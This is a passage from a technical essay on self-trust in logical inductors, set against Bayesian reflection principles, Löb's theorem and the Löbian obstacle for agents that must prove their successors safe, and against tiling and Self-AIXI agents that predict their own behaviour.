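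- Peano arithmetic proves that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1;
- E_n("P_∞(φ)") ≈_n P_n(φ).

The proof that prices converge assumes that the axioms are consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. One way around this is to have the algorithm set all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens. With this change, Peano arithmetic can prove that the limit exists whether or not it is consistent.

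Garrabrant points out that this inductor fails the other condition. The price of a trivially true sentence goes to $1, but the inductor believes that the limiting price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. If, for example, its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to 0.9, its expectation of the limiting price converges to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, although the current price is close to 1. By Non-Dogmatism, the probability of consistency does not converge to 1, so the gap remains.

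A commenter tried a different instruction, under which the deductive process responds to a contradiction by going back to its last consistent set of sentences and adding others that don't contradict it. The prices then converge to sensible values even if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. To show that the inductor trusts these values, the commenter assumed that for all but finitely many days, Peano arithmetic can prove that the price is already close to its limit. But a proof that prices converge doesn't show on which day they are close enough. The commenter later marked the assumption as false and suggested that the construction doesn't work.

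## How does this compare with self-trust in Bayesian and proof-based reasoners?

Before logical induction, philosophers had studied self-trust in Bayesian reasoners, who update their probabilities on what they observe, and logicians had studied it in reasoners that believe only what they can prove. A Bayesian's self-trust can be exact, but the usual argument for it assumes she is certain she will reason well in the future. A proof-based reasoner can trust its future proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

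### What conditioning guarantees

A doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient has an infection. She orders a test that is positive for 90% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients. The probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Infected patients account for 0.36 of this, so after a positive result she should be 0.36/0.6 = 60% sure of an infection. By the same calculation, she should be 10% sure after a negative result. Her expected later probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, the same as her current one.

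Philosophers call this way of revising beliefs *conditioning*. On learning E, the doctor's new probability for A is her old probability for A given E. If she will learn exactly one of the statements B_1, …, B_k, then

Pr(A) = Pr(B_1) · Pr(A | B_1) + … + Pr(B_k) · Pr(A | B_k).

Each Pr(A | B_i) is the probability she will have after learning B_i, so the right side is her expected later probability.

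This equality is exact, whereas No Expected Net Update holds only in the limit. But the doctor must already know what she would conclude from every possible result. A logical inductor doesn't know this in advance, because much of what it will learn is the outcome of calculations it hasn't done yet. Its current prices come to match its expectations of its future prices because traders would otherwise profit.

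A Bayesian's current belief always equals her expected later belief, but as with a logical inductor, this equality doesn't make her beliefs accurate. Suppose she is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time and thinks the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, heads will lead by 10 infinitely often, and so will tails. A lead of 10 makes the odds 1,024 to 1, so she will be 99.9% sure of each false hypothesis infinitely often. The price of a single sentence in a logical inductor can't keep swinging like this, because it converges.

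### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger norm, the *reflection principle*. Write Pr_0 for someone's probabilities now and Pr_1 for their probabilities at some later time. The principle is

Pr_0(A | Pr_1(A) = r) = r.

Given that you will later believe A to degree r, you should believe it to degree r now. The doctor satisfies this. If she learned only that she will be 60% sure tomorrow, she could infer that the test will be positive, and she would be 60% sure today.

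Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 25% chance that he will be 90% sure of A tomorrow. Given that he will be, however, he is only 50% sure of A now. A bookmaker can offer him three bets:

1. Today, the bookmaker buys a ticket from Ben for 50 cents. It pays $1 if A is true, but the bet is off if Ben isn't 90% sure of A tomorrow.
2. Also today, the bookmaker bets that Ben won't be 90% sure tomorrow, winning 10 cents if this is right and losing 30 cents if it is wrong.
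3. Tomorrow, if Ben is 90% sure of A, the bookmaker sells him a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if A is true.

Ben considers each bet fair at the time he makes it. The table shows the bookmaker's gains.

| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is 90% sure and A is true | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ben is 90% sure and A is false | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
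| Ben isn't 90% sure | 0 | 0.10 | no bet | 0.10 |

Ben loses 10 cents whatever happens. As in the trades against a logical inductor, the bookmaker buys A at today's price and resells it at tomorrow's. The second bet ensures that the bookmaker also profits when the resale doesn't happen.

### Drugs and forgetting

Despite this argument, following the principle is sometimes a mistake. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several examples from other philosophers. In one, David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, the reflection principle requires you to be 99% sure now that you can fly.

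William Talbott's example involves forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. Your later probability that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

Frank Arntzenius showed that the problem can arise even if you forget nothing. In his example, monks take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you know your route while you are travelling. But once you arrive, you can't tell whether your memories are real or implanted, so you are only 50% sure that you came by the mountains.

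Van Fraassen (1995) compared such cases to that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He also offered a new argument for the principle that doesn't involve Dutch books. According to Briggs, this argument tries to derive the principle from conditioning, but Jonathan Weisberg found that it confuses the opinions someone might actually come to hold with those they *think* they might come to hold. For example, a person who will condition correctly may still suspect that they won't.

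Briggs therefore adds two conditions. You should follow the reflection principle if you are certain that you will revise your beliefs by conditioning and that whatever you take as evidence will be true. Given some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of your own current probabilities, the principle follows from the laws of probability. If your later probability for A is r, you must have learned some B for which your current Pr(A | B) is r. You may not know which B it will be, but your current probability for A, given that your later one will be r, is an average of these values, so it is also r.

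Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

Pr_0(A | Pr_1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

Here D_r is how much you expect a later belief of r to exceed what true evidence would justify. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a persuasive magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. You also know that if he reports heads, he will make you certain of it. The chance of heads given that report is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so D_1 is 0.05, and your current belief in heads, given that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95. With the drug, D_r is the whole difference between 99% and your current probability, so you should ignore the later belief.

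This corrected formula holds for any coherent set of probabilities, so it doesn't show that anyone should trust themselves. You can use it to work out how much to discount a later belief once you have decided how far wrong that belief is likely to be.

The betting argument still needs an answer, since a bookmaker can take money from the person who expects to take the drug. Briggs argues that this loss reveals *self-doubt*, not incoherence. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, while someone who believes that they hold both beliefs is self-doubting. The self-doubting person must be wrong about something, but what they believe about themselves could be true. In the drug case, the bookmaker profits because the person will accept a terrible bet tomorrow and knows it today, even though their current beliefs are consistent and correct.

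A logical inductor doesn't need to be certain in advance that it will reason well, because its self-trust follows from the logical induction criterion. It is also partly protected from forgetting, because the deductive process only adds sentences, and from drugs, because the "price on day f(n)" in the theorems is the output of a mathematically defined program. A drug would correspond to a fault in the computer running that program, and the theorems give the inductor no reason to trust what a faulty computer prints.

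### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The reflection principle, which treats your later self as an expert, has a further problem when that expert is unsure of its own opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert *modest*.

Suppose there are two possible situations, a and b. The expert thinks a is 70% likely if it is in a, and 40% likely if it is in b. The expert isn't sure in either situation which of these two opinions is its own, since knowing that would settle which situation it is in. If you learn that the expert's probability for a is 70%, you should be certain of a, because the expert has that probability only in a. But under the reflection principle, you should be only 70% sure.

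You can't exactly match the opinions of any modest expert, meaning one that is uncertain what its own opinions are. If you suppose that the expert holds particular opinions, you are certain, on that supposition, that it holds them, but the expert is not. The liar-type sentence λ_n causes the same difficulty for a logical inductor that learns the exact price it will later assign to that sentence.

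One response is to adopt the opinion that the expert would have if it also learned what its opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose you think situations a and b are equally likely, and the expert gives a a probability of only 20% when you are in a and 80% when you are in b. The expert would know which situation it was in if it learned its own opinions, and so would you if you learned them, so you satisfy the revised principle. But you know that the expert's actual opinion will favour the wrong situation. This is a milder version of the perverse reasoner from the discussion of No Expected Net Update. Here too, your belief in a matches the expert's expected belief, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

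Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather have it make any decision for you than make the decision yourself. They ask what this requires of your beliefs. A natural candidate, which they call Simple Trust, uses a threshold instead of an exact value:

Pr(A | the expert's probability for A is at least t) ≥ t.

A threshold works better when the expert is modest. A modest expert might not know that it is at least 70% sure of A, but learning this would plausibly make it more confident of A. You can therefore be at least 70% sure of A without matching any particular number. In the first example, learning that the expert is at least 70% sure of a makes you certain of a, which the threshold allows.

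Simple Trust isn't quite enough, however. In the following example there are three possible situations, and you and the expert are offered a bet.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Your probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert's, in situation 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| The expert's, in situation 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
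| The expert's, in situation 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The probabilities satisfy Simple Trust for every statement about which situation is actual. But the expert will accept the bet in all three situations, and you expect the bet to lose money, so you wouldn't want the expert to decide.

The solution is to apply the threshold to estimates of quantities as well as to probabilities. Dorst and colleagues call this *Total Trust*. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

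E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

The example violates this condition. The expert's estimate of the payoff is always at least 0.30, so learning that it is at least 0.30 tells you nothing, and your estimate stays at −0.26. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when you would let the expert make every decision. It also holds exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

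### How close does the inductor come?

The Self-Trust theorem for logical inductors has nearly the same form as Simple Trust. Multiplying both sides of Simple Trust by the probability of its condition gives an inequality between two products, like the one in the theorem. But the theorem uses a soft indicator instead of a sharp threshold, and it holds only in the limit. With a sharp threshold, a logical inductor would violate Simple Trust, as λ_n shows.

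The weighted theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, gives an approximate version of Total Trust. The earlier derivation of Self-Trust from this theorem works for any quantity X_n between 0 and 1 if the weight is a soft indicator that the inductor's later estimate of X_n exceeds t. It shows that the inductor's current estimate of X_n, conditional on the later estimate exceeding t, is at least about t.

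The inductor also satisfies an approximate version of the reflection principle, which Total Trust doesn't require. Suppose the weight picks out later prices in a narrow range around 0.7, fading smoothly to zero at both ends. If the inductor's expectation of this weight doesn't shrink to zero, its current belief given such a price is close to 0.7. The modest expert in the first example doesn't satisfy this principle, because if you learn that its probability for a is between 0.65 and 0.75, you should be certain of a.

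The difference comes from the Introspection theorem. On a late day, a logical inductor knows its own prices except for tiny errors, so it is barely modest. Dorst and colleagues note that for an expert that is certain of its own opinions, wanting it to make all your decisions is equivalent to following the reflection principle. This equivalence can nearly hold for an expert that is nearly certain.

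Matching the expert's expected opinion is neither necessary nor sufficient for deference. The expert who favours the wrong answer shows that it isn't sufficient. To see that it isn't necessary, suppose you think a and b equally likely, while the expert is 90% sure of a in situation a and 80% sure of b in situation b. You expect its probability for a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not your 0.5. But the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both situations, so you should let it decide.

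### Changing your mind by thinking

A logical inductor changes its prices by computing for longer as well as by observing, so conditioning on observations can't fully explain how it learns. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued on other grounds that conditioning isn't the only rational way to change one's mind, a view he called *radical probabilism*. For example, someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light might become 80% sure that it is red without being able to name anything they have learned for certain.

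A betting argument supports conditioning, but it has a gap that leaves room for Jeffrey's view. Briggs gives it the same form as the argument against Ben, with some bets placed before the evidence arrives. The size of those bets depends on the belief the person will adopt on learning E, so the bookmaker must know that belief in advance. But a mathematician halfway through a difficult proof may have no idea what she will think when she reaches the end, and the bookmaker may not know either.

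A radical probabilist can still defend the principle that current belief should equal expected later belief. If Ben's current probability for A differs from his expected later probability, a bookmaker can profit from the two-share trade described earlier, in which one share pays an amount equal to Ben's later probability for A. The trade works no matter how Ben revises his beliefs.

One objection is that the argument assumes people bet on their own later beliefs. They need probabilities for what they will think, and someone must be able to identify those later beliefs to settle the bets. The argument also doesn't determine which later beliefs to trust. A radical probabilist can trust the conclusions she will reach by thinking without trusting the ones she would have after taking a mind-altering pill. But the theory assumes that some changes of mind belong to her reasoning and others interrupt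 it, without explaining how to tell them apart.

Logical induction overcomes the technical part of this objection. The inductor assigns prices to sentences about its own later prices, a program defines those later prices, and the deductive process eventually settles the bets on those sentences. Whether a particular computer will keep running that program correctly is still an open question, because it depends on the physical world.

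### Löb's theorem

Now consider a reasoner that believes only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms T, such as Peano arithmetic. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". For this reasoner, trusting its future proofs of φ would mean proving

□φ → φ,

or "if I ever prove φ, then φ is true". This looks harmless, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove it only if T can already prove φ.

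The proof uses three facts about T:

- if T proves a sentence, then T also proves that it does so;
- T proves that if it can prove both "A implies B" and A, then it can prove B;
- T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, constructed by the same standard technique as the liar-type sentences. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

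1. T can reason about what would follow if it could prove L. It could then also prove □L → φ, which is equivalent to L, and it could prove □L. Putting these together, it could prove φ. So T proves □L → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → φ.
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
5. From □L and step 2, T proves φ.

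If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could therefore prove every φ, including "1 + 1 = 3", which a consistent T can't do. When φ is "1 + 1 = 3", the sentence □φ → φ amounts to "T never proves that 1 + 1 = 3", which means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore includes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

A proof-based reasoner faces a stricter form of the danger in Ann's case, where expecting a belief was enough to support it. By Löb's theorem, if the reasoner's axioms allowed it to trust its proofs of a false statement, it would prove that statement.

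### Agents that must prove their successors safe

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will have more time and information, so the agent can't predict which actions the successor will take.

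The agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it must get from there to "b is safe", and for that it needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe. Before building the successor, the agent would have to prove that every action the successor might take is safe, which removes most of the benefit of having one. The same problem arises if the successor is the agent itself tomorrow.

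Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can partly avoid it by using stronger axioms than its successor. If its axioms include the statement that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that reasons from T. But that successor can't approve another that reasons from T, so it has to choose one with still weaker axioms, and the axioms get weaker with each generation. Researchers working on tiling have since looked for agents that can avoid this loss.

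### Probability instead of proof

Probabilities offer another way out. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on a related problem in 2013. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent theory like T can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct the liar sentence. Christiano and his co-authors asked whether a reasoner could instead describe its own *probabilities*. They proved that there is a coherent way P to assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about P itself, such that for any numbers a and b,

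if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is therefore certain of any true statement that its probability for φ lies strictly between two given numbers, but it can't always be certain of the exact value. For example, a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.5 must have probability 0.5. If the reasoner were certain of that, it would also be certain that the sentence is false, and the probability would be 0. It can only be certain that the probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around 0.5.

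This is an exact version of the Introspection theorem, and the proof also uses a fixed point. But P is a single set of probabilities for a logically omniscient reasoner, so no program can compute it and there are no later beliefs to trust.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same idea to a reasoner that revises its beliefs. They start from □φ → φ and replace "I will prove φ" with "I will be highly confident of φ". Replacing the sharp confidence threshold with a soft indicator then gives the Self-Trust theorem.

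A logical inductor can handle the case that defeats the proof-based reasoner. Let φ be "1 + 1 = 3" and let the threshold be 0.5. The left side of the Self-Trust theorem is the expected value of a product that is always zero, so it goes to zero. The right side is half the expected value of the soft indicator that the inductor will give φ a probability above 0.5 on day f(n), so that must go to zero too. The inductor therefore becomes almost certain that it won't believe φ on day f(n). T, by contrast, can't prove that it will never prove φ. The inductor avoids this obstacle because it reaches only near-certainty, not proof, and only about a single later day.

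### Trusting the axioms for a limited time

A logical inductor treats its axioms in a similar way, as in the earlier example of a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Let C_n be the sentence "no proof of at most g(n) symbols derives a contradiction from T", where g is any computable function. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, then

P_n(C_n) ≈_n 1.

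T can prove each C_n by checking a finite list of proofs, so this follows from Provability Induction, even if the check takes far longer than n days.

The same argument applies to other axioms, including stronger ones such as those of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that set theory is consistent. But if set theory is consistent, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic still learns to expect no contradiction in set theory proofs up to any computable length.

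Because of Non-Dogmatism, this trust doesn't extend to proofs of every length at once. The inductor can become 99.9% sure that no contradiction will appear among proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols, and later just as sure for 2^(2ⁿ), while remaining, say, only 90% sure that none will ever appear. This limited assurance may be enough for an agent that has to decide whether to rely on its reasoning until a particular day. Neither kind of reasoner can provide a proof that covers all future days.

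## Does trust in future beliefs give trust in future choices?

Dynamic programming suggests a way to turn trusted beliefs into decisions, but it needs estimates of what would follow from each available action, which the self-trust theorems don't supply. If an agent's later estimates of value are reliable, it can choose the action that looks best now and leave every later choice to its later self, because the value of the next state already takes those choices into account. Choosing the best action this way uses the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions, so the agent needs estimates even for actions it never takes.

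Room B in the earlier game shows the gap between trusting future beliefs and trusting future choices. The player can take $2 or try a machine that is worth $3 on average. Suppose the player doesn't know the machine's odds, has to learn from experience, and begins by valuing the machine at $1. The player takes the $2 every time, correctly estimates that room B is worth $2 to someone who plays this way, and correctly expects to make the same estimate tomorrow. Because the player never tries the machine, the $1 estimate is never corrected.

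### Estimates that depend on the action

Let U be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let A_n be its action on day n. The natural estimate of what action a would bring is

E_n(U | A_n = a) = E_n("U · 1(A_n = a)") / P_n("A_n = a").

The self-trust theorems apply to the numerator of this fraction, since it is an ordinary expectation. As with conditioning on an unlikely later price, their guarantee doesn't extend to the whole fraction if the agent becomes less and less likely to choose a.

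In the *five-and-ten problem*, the standard illustration, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Taking the $10 has a utility of 1, and taking the $5 has a utility of 0.5. Suppose a logical inductor gives only a 0.1% chance to the agent taking the $10. The top of the fraction should then be 0.001. If it is 0 instead, an error of one thousandth has reduced the estimated utility of the $10 from 1 to 0. The agent then takes the $5, which confirms that it was unlikely to take the $10. Traders who estimate the utility of the $10 correctly can't profit by betting on it, because those bets are called off whenever the agent takes the $5.

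A proof-based agent can make the same mistake with certainty. Let φ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose the agent has unlimited time to look for a proof of φ, takes the $5 if there is one, and otherwise takes the $10. If φ is provable, the agent takes the $5. The first half of φ is then true, and so is the second half, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. This argument can be formalized using the axioms, so they prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove φ, so the agent takes the $5.

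### Algorithms that predict themselves

Garrabrant has described several small algorithms that use a logical inductor's predictions of their own output. The simplest one outputs "left" if the inductor's probability that it will do so is below 0.5, and otherwise outputs "right". The sentence "the output is left" is then a liar-type sentence, so its probability approaches 0.5 and the output looks random, in that no efficient trader can predict it better than by guessing. With a threshold of 0.1, the output looks like the toss of a coin that lands on "left" 10% of the time.

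Another algorithm plays a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. It picks the side that the inductor estimates is more likely to win, and it might choose right forever. The inductor could estimate the probability of winning as about 0.5 given right and about 0 given left, and since the algorithm never goes left, no result would contradict the second estimate.

This algorithm satisfies all the self-trust theorems. The inductor expects it to win half of its games and expects to make the same estimate later, and both expectations are correct. Its trust in its later beliefs is justified, even though its later choices are as bad as its current one.

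Garrabrant fixes this by forcing the algorithm to explore. The algorithm goes left if the inductor's probability that it will go left is below some small number ε, goes right if the probability that it will go right is below ε, and otherwise picks the side that looks better. The inductor can no longer become certain that the algorithm will go right, since that certainty would make the algorithm go left. The algorithm therefore keeps trying both sides, the inductor learns how often each one wins, and the algorithm eventually goes left all but a fraction ε of the time.

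Another variant goes left with the probability that it went left given that it won, instead of comparing the chances of winning. If it goes left with probability q, it wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so its probability of having gone left, given a win, is 2q/(1 + q). This equals q only if q is 0 or 1. Exploration rules out 0, so this variant also learns to go left.

With ε = 0.02, exploration lowers the algorithm's win rate in this game only from 100% to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. It does far more harm if one of the actions causes lasting damage, since the rule requires the agent to try that action too. Garrabrant concedes that the rule is unattractive, but knows of nothing better for an agent that can't otherwise learn about actions it doesn't take.

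Exploring less and less often to limit the losses from exploring lets traders prevent exploration on a sparse set of days. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and consider days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On those days, one rich trader could hold the estimated chance of winning given left at 0. It never loses money, because the algorithm never goes left and the bets are called off. Another rich trader could hold the price of "the algorithm goes left" just above 1/n, which is high enough to prevent exploration. It pays about 1/n each time for a worthless share, but its losses add up to only about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The algorithm then goes right on every one of those days.

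The same trick works for any exploration rate that shrinks to zero and is quick to compute, if the days are sparse enough. An agent can avoid the trick by exploring infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out, and it can do so while the overall proportion of days on which it explores goes to zero.

### A theorem about trusting one's own actions

An informal theorem about *tiling* for logical inductors avoids the division. An agent tiles if it does not prefer to replace its own way of deciding. On each day the agent takes action 0 or 1, and its utility is a known, computable function of the infinite sequence of its actions. To compare the two actions, the inductor estimates the function's value with 0 or 1 as today's action and the agent's own later choices as the actions on all later days.

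Because the function is explicit, the inductor can calculate what an untaken action would have earned, so the agent solves the five-and-ten problem without exploring. But the function treats the actions as free inputs, so it misdescribes situations in which someone predicts the agent's action and responds to the prediction.

The utility function also has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough run of first actions fixes the utility as closely as desired. One example is

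U = a_1/2 + a_2/4 + a_3/8 + …,

where each a_i is 0 or 1. By day 10, everything the agent can still do is worth at most 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. A theorem that allows an error shrinking to zero would then be trivial, since on late days even the worst possible choices cost almost nothing. The theorem therefore rescales the utility each day by a bound on what is still at stake. In this example, today's action is worth half of the remaining total on every day, however late.

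Now compare the agent with a rival algorithm B that an efficient program can run. The theorem states that, in the limit, the inductor expects the agent's own choices to be at least as good as letting B choose for a fixed number of days and then returning control to the agent. For two days, the proof is a chain:

E_n U(own) ≳_n E_n U(B, own) ≈_n E_n E_n+1 U(B, own) ≳_n E_n E_n+1 U(B, B, own) ≈_n E_n U(B, B, own).

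Here U(B, own) is the rescaled utility if B chooses today's action and the agent chooses all later ones. The first step holds because the agent picks the action that looks best today. The two steps marked ≈_n apply the Expected Future Expectations theorem, first to replace today's estimate with today's expectation of tomorrow's estimate, and then to do the reverse. Between these steps, tomorrow's agent compares its own choice with B's and prefers its own. This is the dynamic programming idea, with self-trust used to carry tomorrow's preference back to today.

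The chain needs a strong assumption. Whenever the agent is about to act, the estimated utility of "whatever I do" must match that of the specific action it will take. This must hold even after B has made the choices for a stretch of days, so the inductor has to make good estimates in situations that the agent would not have created. The proof is also a sketch, and its write-up marks one step about rates of convergence as not rigorously checked.

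Traders may not be able to identify the agent's situation. The inductor prices sentences about all possible sequences of actions, and after 30 days there are more than a billion such sequences. The agent has followed only one of them, and an efficient trader might be unable to work out which. In the theorem, every trader receives a list of the agent's past actions, which solves this problem.

An alternative is to describe the distant past as "whatever this algorithm did" and list only the most recent actions. But if B takes over for long enough, its first actions drop off the list, and the description then refers to what the agent would have done rather than what B did. The guarantee therefore lasts only about as long as the list. More generally, an agent has less reason to consult its later self if it will have forgotten something relevant by then.

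More seriously, the rival B can't depend on the inductor's prices or react to the environment, because an efficient program must be able to write out B's actions in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an improved version of the agent itself, which is the replacement an agent would have most reason to consider.

The number of days also has to stay fixed. For c days, the assumption covers 2^c possible histories, and the inductor can take a different amount of time to learn each one. If the agent needed one more of these equalities every day, and the nth became accurate only on day 2ⁿ, there might never be a day when all the equalities it needed were accurate.

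### Trusting a later self given what one does

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses conditional estimates again. Its agent chooses both an action and the program that will make the next choice. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility, conditional on picking that pair. The argument is meant to show, under four assumptions, that such an agent will keep choosing successors that maximise expected utility.

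1. The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the specific action the agent will take.
2. The environment is fair. Learning that this particular agent chose an action is not bad news about what the action will achieve.
3. The agent can copy its rivals. It works out what any alternative program would do next, so it can do the same without handing over control.
4. The agent trusts its later estimates even after conditioning on its own choice.

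A game against a perfect predictor shows what the first assumption excludes. The agent picks heads or tails and wins only if the predictor guesses wrong, so it always loses. An agent that plugs actions into a formula sees each time that the option it didn't pick would have won. It learns to choose unpredictably, and then values heads and tails at 0.5 each but "whatever I pick" at 0. An agent that conditions on its action values all three at 0, because it knows the predictor will foresee its choice.

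The third assumption matters when the agent doesn't know what a rival program would do. Suppose a fair environment rewards a dance, and the agent only half remembers the steps. A rival program that knows them would do better than the agent could by picking any single movement, so the agent has a reason to hand over control. But if the agent can compute the program's next movement, it can copy that movement and keep control.

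The fourth assumption, *conditional future-trust*, is roughly

E_now(U | φ) = E_now(E_later(U) | φ),

where φ states what the agent will do. The argument supposes that some rival program would be a better successor than a maximiser. Tomorrow's maximiser could copy that rival's action, so it would expect to do at least as well as the rival. Conditional future-trust carries this comparison back to today, where it contradicts the supposition.

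*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* says that conditional future-trust is false in general, but plausible if the later self is certain of φ exactly when φ is true. A commenter objected that logical inductors don't have this property, because they never become certain of a true sentence that the axioms can't settle. For example, let U be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and suppose the price of φ stays at 0.7 forever. Given φ, U is 1. But the later estimate of U will be 0.7 whether or not φ is true, so the right side of the equation is 0.7.

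The author replied that the proof needs the property only for statements about the agent's own action, which the agent will eventually be able to check. The commenter pointed out that checking them eventually is too late, since the proof uses tomorrow's estimate. The author agreed that φ must be resolved by the day of the later estimate, and said they had become less confident about conditional future-trust in general.

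The weighted self-trust theorem supports this narrower claim. If the market has learned by the later day whether φ is true, the later price of φ is close to 1 or 0 and can serve as the weight. The theorem then gives

E_n("U · 1(φ)") ≈_n E_n("E_f(n)(U) · 1(φ)"),

and dividing both sides by the price of φ gives conditional future-trust. An agent can therefore trust its later self given an action that it takes reasonably often, but because of the division, the theorem is silent about actions that it almost never takes.

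Exploration would keep those probabilities up, but it breaks the step that assumes tomorrow's agent takes the action that looks best, because an exploring agent sometimes doesn't. The argument also uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The author hoped that errors would do less harm here than in a long chain, because the argument involves looking only one step ahead.

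### Agents that improve on their own predicted behaviour

Reinforcement learning theorists have built a similar idea into agents that don't use a logical inductor. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer can run. AIXI weights all computable environments by their simplicity, as in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and plans by considering every future course of action.

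In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction. It keeps one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. For each action, it estimates the next reward plus the value of then acting as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, liken this to temporal-difference learning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people may also plan this way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

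In the game with two rooms, suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will take the $2 in room B 80% of the time and use the machine 20% of the time. Room B is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = $2.20. When the agent gets there, it compares $2 with $3 and uses the machine. After many repetitions, the self-model predicts that the agent will use the machine, and the value of room B rises to $3.

A better self-model can change an earlier choice. Suppose the player, after tossing tails, is sometimes offered $3.50 to leave at once. At first the agent accepts, because it values going on at only 1 + 2.20 = $3.20. Once its self-model has improved, it values going on at $4 and refuses. The agent plans only one step ahead at each decision, but the improvements spread back to earlier choices. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same effect for agents that plan k steps ahead. Once the self-model has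 learned to predict k-step planning, planning another k steps on top of it amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

If the player got the $3.50 offer every time, however, the agent might always accept it and so never enter room B, and its self-model might never improve. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report that the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions, as Wyeth had noted. They replace these assumptions with forced exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small fixed probability. The agent then gets close to the best possible value, but a small gap remains because the random actions never stop.

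Self-AIXI also needs a *grain of truth*, meaning that its self-model must include its actual behaviour among the possibilities. This is hard to arrange because the behaviour depends on the model. One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases, much as a logical inductor prices a liar-type sentence so that traders can't predict it. Kim and Lee's result still assumes a grain of truth.

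Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models into one, so that the agent's own action can be evidence about the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, for example, an agent can take its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will cooperate. They require the model to give every possible history nonzero probability, so that estimates are well defined for every action. The model meets this requirement if one of its hypotheses is that everything happens at random.

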